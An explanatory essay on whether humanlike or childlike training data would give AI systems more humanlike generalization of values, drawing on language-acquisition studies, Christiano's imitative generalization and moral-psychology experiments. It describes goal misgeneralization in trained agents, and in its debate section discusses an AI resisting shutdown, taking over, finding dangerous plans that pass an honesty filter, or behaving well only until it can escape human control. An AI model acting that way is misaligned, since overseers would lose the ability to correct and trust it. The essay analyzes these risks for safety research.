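# Would humanlike training data give AI systems more humanlike generalization of values?

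## What does the question ask?

Children learn their language, concepts and first norms from far less data than AI developers give their models, and from a different kind of data. Developmental training tries to narrow that gap by training an AI system on something closer to what a child hears, sees and does. Most of the research is about language, but some researchers also hope that a system trained this way would extend the values people teach it to new situations in ways that people find natural.

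Suppose a teacher uses twelve scenes to teach a norm about property. In six of them, the learner wants a toy that belongs to another child, who is nearby and would object, and the correct answer is to ask first. In the other six, the toy is the learner's own, nobody would object, and the correct answer is to go ahead. Two rules fit all twelve scenes: "ask before using what belongs to someone else" and "ask when somebody nearby would object". Then the learner finds someone else's scooter in an empty playground. The ownership rule requires leaving it there, since there is nobody to ask, while the objection rule allows the learner to take it. A child might well have learned the ownership rule and a machine the objection rule, and the teacher couldn't have known from the twelve scenes, because both would have answered all of them correctly.

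More scenes of the same sort would not help. If six yes-or-no facts describe each scene, such as whether the thing belongs to someone else, whether somebody present would object, and whether there is an emergency, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible scenes. Twelve different scenes settle twelve answers and leave 52 open, so $2^{52}$ rules, about 4.5 quadrillion, match all twelve of the teacher's answers. For any scene outside the lesson, exactly half of those rules give "ask" and half give "go ahead", so a learner with no preference among rules could only guess what to do about the scooter.

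Learners systematically prefer some generalizations over others that fit their training data equally well, and whatever causes that preference is called inductive bias. The standard way to identify a learner's bias is to train it on an ambiguous training set, which is a set of examples that fits two or more rules, as the twelve scenes do, and then test it on new cases where the rules give different answers. A preference for simple rules is the textbook example of an inductive bias, but which rules are simple depends on the concepts a learner already has. "Belongs to someone else" is a simple condition for a learner that already has the concept of ownership, but a complicated one for a learner that has to build that concept from others.

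Linguists have studied a real case of this for decades. To turn "the dog is hungry" into a question, a child could move the first "is" in the sentence or the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only on sentences like "the dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces nonsense. Children between three and five mostly behave as if they had the main-clause rule. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested neural networks trained on 8.5 million words of what adults say to young children, a little under the low end of what a three-year-old has heard. The networks leaned toward rules based on word order and did not show the children's preference for the main-clause rule.

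### Built-in bias and learned bias

A result like that one points to the learner's inductive bias, which can be built in or learned. Built-in bias is present before any data arrive and comes from the architecture, the training objective and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers). Learned bias comes from earlier training and affects how the model learns later. Developmental training can only change learned bias, so how far it could make a model generalize like a child depends largely on how much of a child's way of generalizing comes from experience.

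Word learning shows how hard it is to separate the two in children. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) fitted a growth curve to vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. The curve's exponent measures how fast evidence for words builds up. If it is 1, hearing a word at age three adds as much evidence as hearing one at age one, and if it is higher, the later hearing adds more. The children's exponents averaged between 10.6 and 13.3 across five datasets. Copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had exponents around 1 after training on up to 24 million words of child-directed speech. Frank offers two kinds of explanation for the children's results. Their memory and processing speed mature, and they also learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already have to get more out of each new sentence. Only learning to learn is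 learned bias in the sense above, and the vocabulary data don't separate its effect from that of maturation.

Learned bias matters most in a language model when training moves from pretraining to fine-tuning. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They do most of their deliberate teaching of values after pretraining, when the model is already biased toward some rules over others, and this bias affects what it learns from the later training.

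*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes how earlier training affects later learning in a very simple network that learns one function and then a related one. The final error, measured as the squared distance between the true second function and the learned one, depends on the network's initialization, how far the two tasks rely on the same inputs, and how many examples the second task supplies. The evidence for full-sized language models is rougher. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining still showed in behaviour after identical later training, although the method also needed a later step to tie the changes to the model's persona.

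### What is in a data diet?

A data diet is the amount, kind and order of the data a learner trains on, and the channel through which it arrives. Interaction is one such channel, but it differs from the others because a learner that acts can change what data it gets next.

The amount of data is the easiest part to compare. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child takes in 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. By age 12 that adds up to 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up to 100 million as the data budget for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. Other estimates are similar. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years, while Frank gives 30 to 40 million by age three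 as a rough upper bound. For an average person of college age, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million.

By comparison, *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) gives 33 trillion for its V4-Pro model. That is 330,000 times the 100-million-word budget and more than 90,000 times the college student's 350 million words. Tokens are often fragments of words, so the real ratios are somewhat smaller, but estimates of how much children hear differ by far too little to close the gap.

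The kind of data is much harder to compare than the amount. Children mostly get simple speech. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* reports an average sentence length of 4.5 tokens in its transcripts of child-directed speech, against 15.1 in the text used to train its models. About 17 percent of Llama 3's training data was computer code. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company could make the comparison. Islam and Zaman audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that 37 met their standard for disclosing the size of the training data, but only three met it for the mix of subject areas and two for the mix of languages. There is also no single childhood mix to copy, because the amount of child-directed speech varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups, as Warstadt and colleagues point out. Their own corpus is a compromise, with roughly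 56 percent transcribed or scripted speech and 40 percent material intended or suitable for children (the two overlap).

Order means the sequence in which the data arrive. Developers usually shuffle their training data. Frank notes that parents do not typically tune their language to their child's level of development, so a curriculum that goes from easy to hard may be less childlike than it seems.

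The channel matters because a word count leaves out most of what a child takes in. A child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound but can usually see the people and things being discussed, whereas a language model gets text already cut into units. Comparing the two word for word is therefore a bit misleading in both directions. The model also only observes during pretraining, whereas people answer a child, correct it and follow its gaze. Such interaction may matter even in transcripts. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small language models on the recorded speech of 20 individual families and found that, beyond the amount of data, the best predictors of a model's performance were a combination of how the words were distributed and how the conversation went back and forth.

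### What would count as humanlike?

Value generalization is how a learner extends norms or preferences to cases that its teachers never covered. Even mild values can generalize in unexpected ways. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training language models toward values such as open-mindedness or justice also made them use more empathetic language and offer the user more validation. A person who took a lesson about justice to heart would not obviously start offering people more validation.

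To generalize as people do, a machine has to extend what it learns to the same new cases, make the same exceptions, and be about as confident in its judgments. A learner that leaves the scooter alone should also leave alone a stranger's unlocked phone, even though a phone looks nothing like a toy. But it should grab somebody's rope without asking when a swimmer is drowning. If 95 people in 100 would leave the scooter and only 55 in 100 would leave a coin on the pavement, the learner should give probabilities near 0.95 and 0.55. A learner that gave 0.99 in both cases would match the majority but be too confident about the coin, so it would have no reason to stop and check.

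A system that meets this standard may still behave badly, because people bend norms in their own favour and a faithful copy would do the same. Knowing human values is also different from generalizing as humans do. A language model that has read thousands of pages about property can predict what people would say about the scooter, but it might still act on the objection rule after learning from the twelve scenes. The test therefore has to measure how the lesson changed the model's behaviour.

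### A chain of three claims

The case for using developmental training to convey values rests on three claims. The first is that training data shapes a learner's inductive biases. The second is that biases in language and perception carry over to values. The third is that it is easier to teach values to a learner whose biases are closer to ours.

To test whether training data shapes a model's biases, researchers need to hold the architecture, objective and optimizer fixed, vary only the initial training data, and then train every model on the same ambiguous examples. Varying the data while keeping the learner fixed is called controlled rearing, and Feng and colleagues did this. But their tests score right and wrong answers, and such a score can rise without any change in which rule a model prefers when two rules fit. The claim also requires the model's biases to become more like a child's,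 and a smaller or simpler dataset could easily change them without making them more childlike.

The step from language and perception to values needs a different sort of evidence. Changing a learner's bias in grammar or vision, leaving its moral training alone, and checking whether its handling of a norm like the one about property also changes would be more persuasive than finding a correlation. A correlation would be easy to find and wouldn't show much, since more capable models may simply match people better on everything. At first glance, this step looks like the weakest in the argument, because there is no obvious reason why a learner that sorts objects by shape, as people do, should also see why the rope is an exception.

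Ease of teaching is simple to measure by teaching the same norm to different learners and counting the examples each one needs before its answers on new cases match the teacher's. Bayesian probability theory predicts how many fewer examples a learner with humanlike biases should need. The comparison has to be between learners of similar ability, because a model with a lot of knowledge might need few examples despite strange biases.

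One claim can also be true while the other is false. Humanlike biases could be very useful for teaching values even if humanlike training data is a poor way to give AI systems those biases. In that case, it would make sense to look for another way.

### Who proposes it?

The idea goes back to Alan Turing (1950), who suggested writing a program for a "child machine" and educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult mind. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, and he hoped the initial state would be simple, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." His goal was intelligence rather than safety, but he saw a problem that anyone teaching values by reinforcement still has. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive, so the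 teacher needs other channels too.

The recent proposals are explicitly about safety. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, a position paper with no experiment, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) want developers to bring a model up somewhat like a child. The training data would include values from the first token, frame lessons as first-person experience and social exchange, and run from simple to complex. They expect existing language models to rewrite today's huge corpora in this form, so they would not reduce the amount of data. Shah's *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up* proposes training data closer to what a child encounters, with text restricted by age. It attributes many safety problems to gaps between how models generalize and how humans learn concepts over time.

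Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, also sees unreliable generalization as a problem, but he doesn't propose humanlike training data as the solution. In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models need so much more data than people, and why it is so much harder to teach them what we want, regardless of the amount of data. Sutskever suggested that the fragile way AI systems learn human values may be another instance of unreliable generalization. He granted that evolution may have given people a strong head start in vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and coding well, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have given people a similar head start. He took this as a sign that humans may have "just better machine learning, period". If he is right, the important difference is in the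 learning procedure, and a model could be trained on exactly the data a child gets and still not generalize like a child.

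## Why would humanlike biases make values easier to convey?

When people teach a value by example, they rely on the learner to fill in what the examples leave out. A parent who scolds a child for taking a classmate's pencil doesn't go on to cover bicycles and sandwiches. Between people this mostly works, because teacher and learner tend to fill the gaps in the same way. If a machine filled them that way too, people could teach it just as loosely. The argument has four premises:

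1. The examples in a lesson fit many different rules.
2. The learner's inductive bias determines which of those rules it learns.
3. Neural networks have different inductive biases from people.
4. The teacher is a person, and stops giving examples once they would be enough for another person.

If all four are true, a network will sometimes learn a rule that the teacher didn't intend, and nothing in the lesson will reveal the mistake. A network with biases closer to the teacher's would make fewer such mistakes from the same examples.

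The first premise, which the twelve scenes about borrowing toys illustrated, holds for neural networks in general. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match a training set and still disagree on other inputs. The argument also needs the fourth premise, because a teacher who knew exactly how a network's biases differed from her own could choose examples that correct for the difference.

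### A "wrong" prior

A learner's prior is the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, which is one way to express an inductive bias in numbers. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that anyone who fits a neural network to data is implicitly using the wrong prior. Training might favour the function with the smallest weights, or the one the optimizer finds most easily, and neither has much to do with what a sensible person would conclude from the same data. As a result, networks need more data than they should and generalize in ways that people don't endorse.

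The extra data mostly adds expense, but Christiano considered the bad generalization a safety problem because it could do the most harm on questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers can train a model only on questions where people can recognize a good answer, and a model could fit that training equally well by giving the true answer or by giving the answer a person would give. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) describes giving the humanlike answer as a natural but pathological way to generalize, since a model could keep giving that answer even when it had the information to give a better one.

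Christiano also worried that many different goals would lead a system to predict well as long as someone was checking its predictions, and that the simplest program that predicts well might have one of those goals. He thought it was unclear how serious either problem would be in practice.

### Borrowing the human prior

Christiano's remedy was to let people do the generalizing. Barnes, who worked on the idea with him, calls it imitative generalization and explains it with photographs of dogs. Suppose that every husky in a labelled collection is standing on snow, while some of the huskies in a new, unlabelled collection are on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Both rules fit the labelled photos perfectly, so the network won't necessarily learn the one about dogs. A person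 would dismiss the rule about white pixels as silly, even without knowing what a husky looks like.

The method turns that judgment into numbers:

1. People rate how plausible various sets of labelling instructions are. Call a set of instructions $z$. A model learns to predict these ratings, which gives a human prior, $P(z)$.
2. People judge how likely a label $y$ is for a photo $x$, assuming that the instructions $z$ are correct. Another model learns to predict these judgments, $P(y \mid x, z)$.
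3. A computer searches for the instructions $z^*$ that score highest on the labelled collection $D$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

4. People use $z^*$ to label a random sample of the new photos. A final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

While the search is running, people keep supplying fresh judgments so that the two models stay accurate on whatever instructions the search has reached.

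The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, leaving out a constant that is the same for every $z$. Instructions about white pixels and instructions about wolf-like dogs have the same sum over $D$ because they predict the same labels there. They differ only in $\log P(z)$, which comes from people. The final model does not have to generalize from snow to grass on its own, because it trains on a random sample of the photos it has to label.

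If there were only a few hundred photos, people could look through them and write the instructions themselves. But Christiano had in mind datasets of perhaps billions of examples, far more than anyone could study.

Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The instructions might have to be enormously long, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, is hard to put into words. It is also hard to judge how probable a long text is. Someone who is 99 percent sure of each of 1,000 independent statements should give the whole set a probability of about 0.00004. Real statements also depend on one another in ways nobody could keep track of. An annotated neural network could replace much of the text, but somebody would have to notice if the part labelled "husky detector" really detects snow.

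Imitative generalization leaves the network's biases unchanged and avoids using the network in situations where they would matter much, while developmental training tries to change the biases. Developmental training would require less work from the people involved, but they would have no explicit instructions to inspect.

### The coin at the end of the level

The husky example is hypothetical, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same kind of mistake in a trained agent. They used reinforcement learning to train it on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin"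 and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward was correct, so a better reward would not have helped. The failure is less obvious from the raw success rates, because the coin is often on the agent's path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

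The best evidence that bias determined what the agent learned comes from comparing its two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Both learned from the same levels, but they made different mistakes. The critic gave high estimates at the end wall whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there and kept moving right. They concluded that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although the training fitted a preference for shape just as well as one for colour.

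A person would probably have gone for the coin, but only because people have come across coins before. The agent started with no experience, and nothing in its levels showed that the coin mattered more than the wall. The bias a person would bring to the game is largely learned, so different training data could supply it.

Yet training on a great deal of human text didn't prevent a similar mistake in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the correct behaviour was to ask the user for both values and then answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when it had to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once all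 the variables were known. The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering". It is hard to imagine a person learning the second rule, as Gopher did. The example shows that such mistakes can survive pretraining on human text, but because Gopher is an old model, it is weak evidence of how common they are today.

### What a bias costs in examples

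Bayesian probability shows how a difference in bias affects teaching. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the rule "do not deceive", and every example in the lesson is either a plain lie or a plain truth. The rule "do not utter falsehoods" fits those examples just as well. But it would allow a car seller to mention, truthfully, that a car has had only one owner so that the buyer won't ask about the flood it was in. It would also forbid a novelist from writing falsehoods that deceive nobody.

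Say that a person starts out at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the deception rule, which is a probability of 90 percent, and a model starts out at 1 to 9, or 10 percent. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) Each example multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that example if the deception rule is the intended one, divided by its probability if the falsehood rule is:

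$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \text{starting odds} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

A plain lie is wrong under both rules, so its ratio is 1. A thousand plain lies multiply the odds by $1^{1000} = 1$, so the person stays at 90 percent and the model stays at 10 percent.

Now the teacher adds the car seller example and marks the seller's remark as wrong. Suppose a teacher with the deception rule in mind would do this 95 percent of the time, and a teacher with the falsehood rule in mind would do it only 5 percent of the time, by mistake. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the model's odds in favor of the deception rule rise from 1:9 to 19:9. Another example of the same strength raises them to 361:9.

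| Examples so far | Person's probability for "do not deceive" | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 ambiguous ones | 90% | 10% |
| The same, plus one telling one | 99.4% | 68% |
| The same, plus two telling ones | 99.97% | 98% |

Two examples is not many, and even a model that began at a million to one against the deception rule would need only five to consider it more likely than not. So a few examples can correct a strange bias if the teacher knows which rival rule to exclude. Knowing that is harder, because even a thousand correct answers give her no reason to suspect that the learner might have picked up the falsehood rule.

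A teacher can include some telling examples by chance. If one example in a thousand is telling, a teacher who never thinks about the problem will need about 2,000 examples, on average, to include two telling ones. But many rival rules could fit the same examples of honesty. The learner also has to work out how honesty applies to white lies, bluffing at poker and keeping quiet, and the telling examples for some of these might be much rarer. A learner that shares the teacher's biases starts out roughly right on all of them, so the teacher doesn't have to list them.

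The teacher could also just state the rule, which is an obvious thing to try with a language model. "Do not deceive" works like one very informative example, but much of the uncertainty is then about what "deceive" means, and someone still has to decide whether a bluff at poker counts.

A real model's starting odds come largely from pretraining and may be hard to change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. If that is typical, the starting odds may be far more lopsided than 1 to 9, or later examples may count for less than Bayes' rule implies.

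### Would enough data make the bias irrelevant?

Statisticians often point out that learners with different priors end up agreeing once they have enough data. For very broad priors this is close to a theorem. A prior $P$ is universal if, for every computable prior $Q$, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $P(x) > c\,Q(x)$ for all possible data $x$. A learner's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The total surprisal of $P$ can therefore exceed that of $Q$ by at most $\log(1/c)$, however much data arrives. Christiano accepts this but replies that it is much less helpful when data is finite. The guarantee also covers only data that arrives, so two learners could agree about plain lies forever and still disagree about the car seller if no car seller ever came up.

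Data works very well when the examples distinguish between the possible rules. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. This is probably the best evidence against bothering with humanlike biases, since adding a little variety is far easier than developing a new kind of training. But the researchers knew to move the coin because they already knew that the agent might confuse it with the end of the level.

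Informative examples also have to affect the training score. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. In training, it had earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield, so it had the information it needed. But an agent that overvalued shields could still do well in 25 steps, so training didn't correct it, whereas training with 100-step episodes did.

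Developers may be unable to supply informative examples for the situations that matter most to safety. For instance, nobody would give a powerful AI system a real opportunity to seize control just to correct its response. The system's behaviour in such situations depends on how it generalizes from everything else it has learned.

Developers can change a system's biases without changing its training data, though. *CoinRun* also tested an agent with a different learning algorithm, which kept learning in the new levels without receiving reward information there. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. So a better algorithm can sometimes find the intended goal when the rewards alone don't determine it. This supports the idea that biases matter, but weakens the idea that they have to come from childlike training data.

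### Whose biases?

A humanlike learner would copy people's faults too, since sharing a teacher's biases makes the teacher easier to understand even when the teacher is wrong. Shared biases help convey the values that people usually have in mind, but they don't always help with others. Someone training a fact-checker to flag only false statements, for example, would have to think of examples that distinguish this rule from the one a humanlike learner would otherwise infer.

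Shared mistakes are also harder to notice, which gives a learner that thinks differently from its teacher one advantage. When a learner asks "What's 6?", the teacher can see at once that something has gone wrong. But if teacher and learner both overlook the same group of people when they think about who could be harmed, neither is likely to notice the mistake.

Christiano's scheme partly addresses the problem of bad human judgment. The people who rate the instructions could think them over with help from AI systems, and could adopt the network's prior on any matter where they decided it was better than their own. Training on childlike data includes no similar review of the biases a model picks up.

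People also disagree with one another, but they can often still trust each other to act well. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) imagines two people, Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty but would judge some wacky hypothetical cases differently. They agree on basically all everyday cases, and someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to be dishonest in it. A machine with biases in the human range would differ from people much as Bob differs from Sally.

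### Could an AI with alien motives still be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that strange biases are fatal. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques. In a November 2025 essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. Current techniques give an AI a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. The world that such an AI would most want is basically worthless by human standards. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so it would.

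Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured that current AI systems mostly behave oddly only in extreme cases. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, part of the book's online material, they reply that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would have so many more options. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to human taste. A liking for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily in the environment where they evolved, but people later invented foods like Oreos, which satisfy that liking without being healthy.

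Carlsmith thinks this argument demands far more than safety requires. He accepts that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that optimized the whole future without accepting correction, but he doesn't think anyone should try to build that. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely. Their safety depends on how they act on the inputs they actually encounter that give them a chance to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or taking over. Weird behaviour on other inputs is tolerable, and so is weird behaviour on these as long as it isn't catastrophic.

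His main example is "schmonesty", an invented concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but diverges from honesty in certain other cases. Suppose an AI motivated by honesty is safe because it refuses to lie even when lying would bring it power. An AI motivated by schmonesty may be just as safe if it also refuses to lie in those cases. Similarly, image classifiers probably don't see as people do, since researchers can alter pictures in ways that fool a classifier but not a person, but they still do reasonably well on new photos of cats.

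Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photo also takes a less exact concept than creating the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith hopes that an AI can use honesty as a filter, which is more like recognition. The AI would reject dishonest actions and choose among the rest on other grounds, without trying to be as honest as possible.

A filter can still miss some dangerous plans, and Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with ambitious long-term goals might search for a plan that gets through. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and passes the filter. An AI that considers 10,000 independent plans has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one such plan, and it may well choose that plan if it serves the goal better than the others. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they say that the best solutions tend to be extreme. Humanlike biases would not remove the problem, because a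 thorough search could also find plans that satisfy an ordinary human idea of honesty but are still dangerous.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay rejects the comparison with classifiers, arguing that an AI that simply maximized reward would behave well while it couldn't escape human control, and that it would be no surprise if it stopped once it could. Good behaviour on new inputs before then would be weak evidence of how the AI would behave afterwards.

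If Carlsmith is right, safety doesn't require humanlike motives, but they would still be useful. He grants that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will act in a new case, and he calls relying on alien motives in smarter-than-human systems extremely dangerous. By "human-like" he means only that the motives use human concepts, so an AI that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives.

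He also doubts that current models are as alien as the argument assumes. Pretraining on a vast amount of human writing gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers try to attach motives to those concepts. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness that natural selection could turn into a motive. But if humanlike concepts come from training on so much text, a model trained on a child-sized dataset might not acquire them.

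## How do people generalize values, and how do current models differ?

Psychologists study how people generalize norms by teaching them made-up rules from a few examples and then asking about cases the examples didn't cover. The answers provide a standard for judging machines and show how much people differ from one another.

### Doing and allowing

Suppose a child sees three classmates get into trouble for knocking over somebody's block tower. She will probably conclude that she mustn't knock over towers. But what she saw also fits the rule that she must keep towers from falling, which would require her to catch one about to topple by itself.

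When examples fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, people generally choose the narrow one. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues taught people unfamiliar rules by showing them violations. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, reports that when every example showed a person doing something that caused an outcome, learners extended the rule to similar cases with other actions and outcomes, but not to a person who failed to prevent the outcome. To teach learners that the rule covered such failures, the experimenters had to include some among the examples.

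Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single violation in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome was enough for people to infer an act-based rule. Such a rule forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it. This preference for the narrower rule is an inductive bias.

### The size principle

Nichols and colleagues explain the preference with the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. When two rules fit the examples and one covers only part of what the other covers, the examples favour the narrower rule, and each further example favours it more. If the teacher had the broader rule in mind, it would be a suspicious coincidence that all her examples also fit the narrower one.

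Say that the narrow rule forbids two kinds of case and the broad rule forbids those two and two more. If a teacher picks examples at random from whatever her rule forbids, the probability of $n$ particular examples $D$ under a rule $h$ is

$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

For three examples that all fit the narrow rule, this gives $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$ for the narrow rule and $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$ for the broad one. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and ten such examples would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

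*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend secretly picks a die with six to ten sides, rolls it twelve times, and never gets above five. Any of her dice could have produced these rolls, but they are about 460 times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

The principle depends on how the learner thinks the teacher chose the examples. In the earlier calculation about honesty, a thousand plain lies left the odds unchanged because the learner treated only the labels as evidence. A learner who also considers why the teacher chose those examples can learn something from them even though they fit both rules. So two learners with the same prior can draw different conclusions from the same examples if only one considers the teacher's choice.

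### Who does the rule apply to?

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether the size principle also applies to who a rule covers. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually divided into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. The adults then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each said to be breaking a rule by wearing one. They had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule too.

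If a rule applied to everybody, it would be unlikely for all four violators to come from a group that makes up only 20 percent of the island. The size principle therefore favours a rule about that group alone by $(1/0.2)^4 = 625$ to 1. If the group makes up 80 percent of the island, the ratio is only about 2.4 to 1. In a final condition, the whole island belonged to one group, and the participants judged an outsider. The researchers also ran the 20 and 80 percent conditions with 120 children aged five to eight.

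| Violators' group, as a share of the island | Unbiased learner applies the rule to the other group | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The "unbiased learner" follows the formula and initially gives both rules the same probability. Adults moved in the direction it predicts but applied the rule broadly far more often than it would. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out expecting norms to be inclusive.

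But a single prior of that kind cannot produce the adults' answers. If we treat the percentages as degrees of belief, adults would have to start with odds of about 243 to 1 in favour of the inclusive rule in the 20 percent condition, but only about 2 to 1 in the 80 percent condition. It seems more likely that they gave four examples much less weight than the formula does, perhaps because they doubted that the violators in the video were picked at random. A machine that followed the size principle exactly would give a probability near 1 to answers that more than a quarter of adults disagree with, so its confidence would not be humanlike.

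Children of different ages generalized the rule differently, so it is unclear which humans a humanlike machine should resemble. In the 20 percent condition, five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 66 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for seven- and eight-year-olds. The younger children's judgments hardly depended on the size of the group, although the way they stated the rule did somewhat. A model that matched a five-year-old would generalize this norm quite differently from the adults who had to teach it.

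### Do people learn to prefer narrow rules?

Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn to prefer act-based rules because most of the rules they come across are act-based, though the preference could instead be innate. On their account, someone who has met many act-based rules forms an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are usually like, and applies it to the next rule.

They tested this by varying the rules that people learned first. Some participants learned three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, while others learned three that prohibited producing one. When both groups then had to learn a new rule, those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that the new rule prohibited allowing too. In a second study, three such rules had more effect than one. In a third, participants who had seen laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely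 to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

This is encouraging for developmental training because it shows that earlier data can change how a learner generalizes a norm, at least in people and over the course of an experiment. It doesn't show that children acquire their original preference the same way, since people could be born with a bias that experience can still shift.

The size principle also leaves much unexplained. It only compares rules that the learner can already formulate, and a rule about intentionally causing harm requires the concepts of intention, cause and harm. A learner without those concepts might group the examples differently, and the size principle would then favour a narrow but strange rule. It is also unclear how simple examples of violations could teach a concept like negligence, which requires comparing what a person did with the precautions she could have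 taken.

May points out that many everyday wrongs are failures to act, such as not repaying a debt, not washing the dishes or forgetting a birthday. The account can allow for these if children get enough examples, but they are too common to treat as exceptions. He also notes that parents rarely state the exceptions to a rule like "don't lie", so children may have to learn about white lies from how people react to them.

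People can also go beyond the examples by asking what a rule is for. *Learning social rules* objects that moral rules differ from arbitrary ones in this way. Someone who understands the purpose of a law can recognize a loophole, even if every example she has seen is consistent with the loophole. May describes many Americans changing their minds about gay relationships after people they already loved and respected came out. These Americans noticed an inconsistency in their own views and resolved it, which doesn't look much like estimating a rule's scope from a sample.

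May suggests using AI to test Nichols's account. If AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that might be evidence against the account. But such a failure would be hard to interpret, because the system might lack a concept that the children already had.

### Pajamas and punches

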